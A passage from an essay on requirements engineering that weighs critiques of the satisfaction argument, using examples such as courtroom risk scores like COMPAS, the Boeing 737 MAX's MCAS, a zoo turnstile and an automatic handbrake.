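If g is 1 point and the limit is 5, then p can be at most 2 points, or two departures in every hundred cases. With ten departures in every hundred, the difference could be as large as 21 points. This is the worst case, not a forecast, but it expresses the concern about judges as a number that a court can check.

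On the framing trap, Selbst and colleagues agree with Jackson. They say that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as criminal justice, and not of the tools inside them, and Jackson likewise puts requirements in the world. Developers fall into the trap when they prove that the software meets its specification (S) and present this as proof that the requirement (R) is met. They can avoid it by drawing the boundary of the analysis around at least one technical and one social element, as a problem diagram with a box for the judge does.

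The formalism trap is harder to escape. ProPublica journalists found that COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, had unequal error rates across groups. Its maker replied that the score was fair because it was equally accurate across groups. An analyst could write either condition as the requirement R. Selbst and colleagues argue that one cannot choose between conflicting definitions of fairness on mathematical grounds, and that the choice depends on the setting. Someone screening job applications may worry less about letting a weak candidate through, since an interview follows, while in criminal justice a wrong prediction of high risk can keep a person in jail.

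Some requirements cannot be stated as conditions on outcomes alone. Under American law, an employer may not dismiss someone because of race, but the same dismissal for another reason may be legal. To write this as a requirement, the analyst would have to designate "because of race", which courts argue about case by case.

Requirements can also change while everything else stays the same. Selbst and colleagues imagine a community that adopts a risk tool to keep fewer people in jail, then elects a local government that wants to use it to keep more people there. The program and its specification may be the same as before, and a proof that they meet the old requirement is still valid, but the new government has a different requirement.

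### Assumptions that fail in combination

Nancy Leveson objects to the form in which analysts write W. In her accident model, STAMP, safety is a control problem. Software, operators, managers and regulators all have to keep the system within safe limits, and each needs accurate feedback about what they control. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate, even if no component has failed. A list of assumptions about separate domains can therefore miss the cause of an accident.

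Seater and colleagues' rule that each assumption concern a single domain would have separated facts about the Boeing 737 MAX that somebody needed to consider together. An expert on sensors could have judged how often an angle-of-attack sensor fails, and an expert on pilots could have judged how quickly pilots react to an unwanted tail movement. But the sensor fault that caused this movement also distracted the pilots with other warnings.

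Writing the assumption down would not have been enough either, because Boeing extended MCAS after a test in its own simulator had cast doubt on the assumption. Leveson's approach focuses on who should have received the test result and who was responsible for reconsidering the safety argument when the design changed.

Analysts can put both points into the framework. They can write an assumption about how pilots respond when a sensor has failed, and add an expectation that engineers will repeat the simulator tests after every change to MCAS. KAOS allows agents to be people, so they can even assign someone that task. But they have to think of these links first, and sorting statements by domain does little to help them do so. Leveson's objection is therefore strong against the usual way of organising W, but weaker against the satisfaction argument itself.

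### Better and worse solutions

In 2008, Ivan Jureta, John Mylopoulos and Stéphane Faulkner made the more technical objection that the framework has no place for attitudes, such as preferring one acceptable design to another. People who want a system express attitudes as well as beliefs, desires and intentions. Roughly speaking, W can record their beliefs, R their desires and S what the developers intend the machine to do. But W, S ⊢ R is either true or false, so it cannot rank the designs that satisfy R.

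The turnstile example supports these objections. The specification allows the machine to lock the barrier immediately after the last paid push or to wait a little. Jackson and Zave prefer the machine that waits because it runs more smoothly, but their requirements do not mention smoothness, so their reason is not part of the argument.

They could add a requirement, for example that the machine should lock the barrier no more than 200 times a day. This makes the preference checkable, but somebody has to invent a limit for a matter of degree. A machine that locks the barrier 201 times would fail, and one that locks it 50 times would count as no better than one that locks it 200 times. Jureta and his colleagues instead extended the definition of the problem so that people's evaluations can help compare solutions. The satisfaction argument remains useful for finding acceptable designs, but choosing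 among them requires a second step.

### Choosing where the machine ends

Van Lamsweerde replies to critics of a fixed boundary that the boundary is "rarely fixed a priori". For the handbrake, a button, a spoken command and a signal from the engine would each involve different shared phenomena and give the machine a different share of the work. Van Lamsweerde considers comparing such boundaries an important part of requirements engineering.

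The same comparison for the court would include more than a choice of fairness formula:

| Design | What the court would rely on |
|---|---|
| The program recommends and the judge decides | Judges seldom depart from the recommendations, or do so evenly |
| The program's recommendation is binding | The scores are good enough to decide individual cases without a judge's discretion |
| A program reminds defendants of their hearings | Defendants receive the messages and are able to attend |
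| No program, and a presumption of release for non-violent charges | Enough defendants attend without any prediction |

Selbst and colleagues mention such a presumption as an alternative to risk assessment, and recommend considering whether to build anything before turning to the other traps. Van Lamsweerde's procedure does not quite include this step, since he says a software project aims to improve the world by building some machine. Analysts can easily add the bottom row, but a software company hired by the court to build a program has little reason to.

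Choosing among the rows also requires preferences, so van Lamsweerde's reply supports Jureta and his colleagues instead of refuting them. The reply also does not answer Goguen's question, because judges, defendants and voters may rank the rows differently. Suchman's point applies to every row, because each depends on people who will interpret their instructions in circumstances the designers did not foresee.

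Jackson and Zave accept that designing an environment together with its machine is a legitimate view, but this concession answers less than it seems to. They mention this view while comparing their paper with work on composite systems, and set it aside as irrelevant to the technical question of how requirements differ from specifications. Their method applies once the zoo in their example has chosen a turnstile, so it does not help the zoo decide between a turnstile, a ticket seller and free entry.

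Even a well-chosen boundary may need to move. Van Lamsweerde distinguishes the world as it is, the world with the new machine, and later worlds in which people have become used to the machine. Drivers with an automatic handbrake may want features they would not have thought of before. He also asks whether designers should consider a thief who releases the brake. Security work requires analysts to include attackers, but he gives no rule for how many kinds to include.

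Selbst and colleagues accept that nobody can design for every social circumstance. They ask developers to state which parts of the social system a guarantee covers. For the risk program, developers would then promise a difference of at most 5 points on the condition that, in each group, judges depart from the recommendation in no more than 2% of cases. A defence lawyer could check that condition against the court's records.
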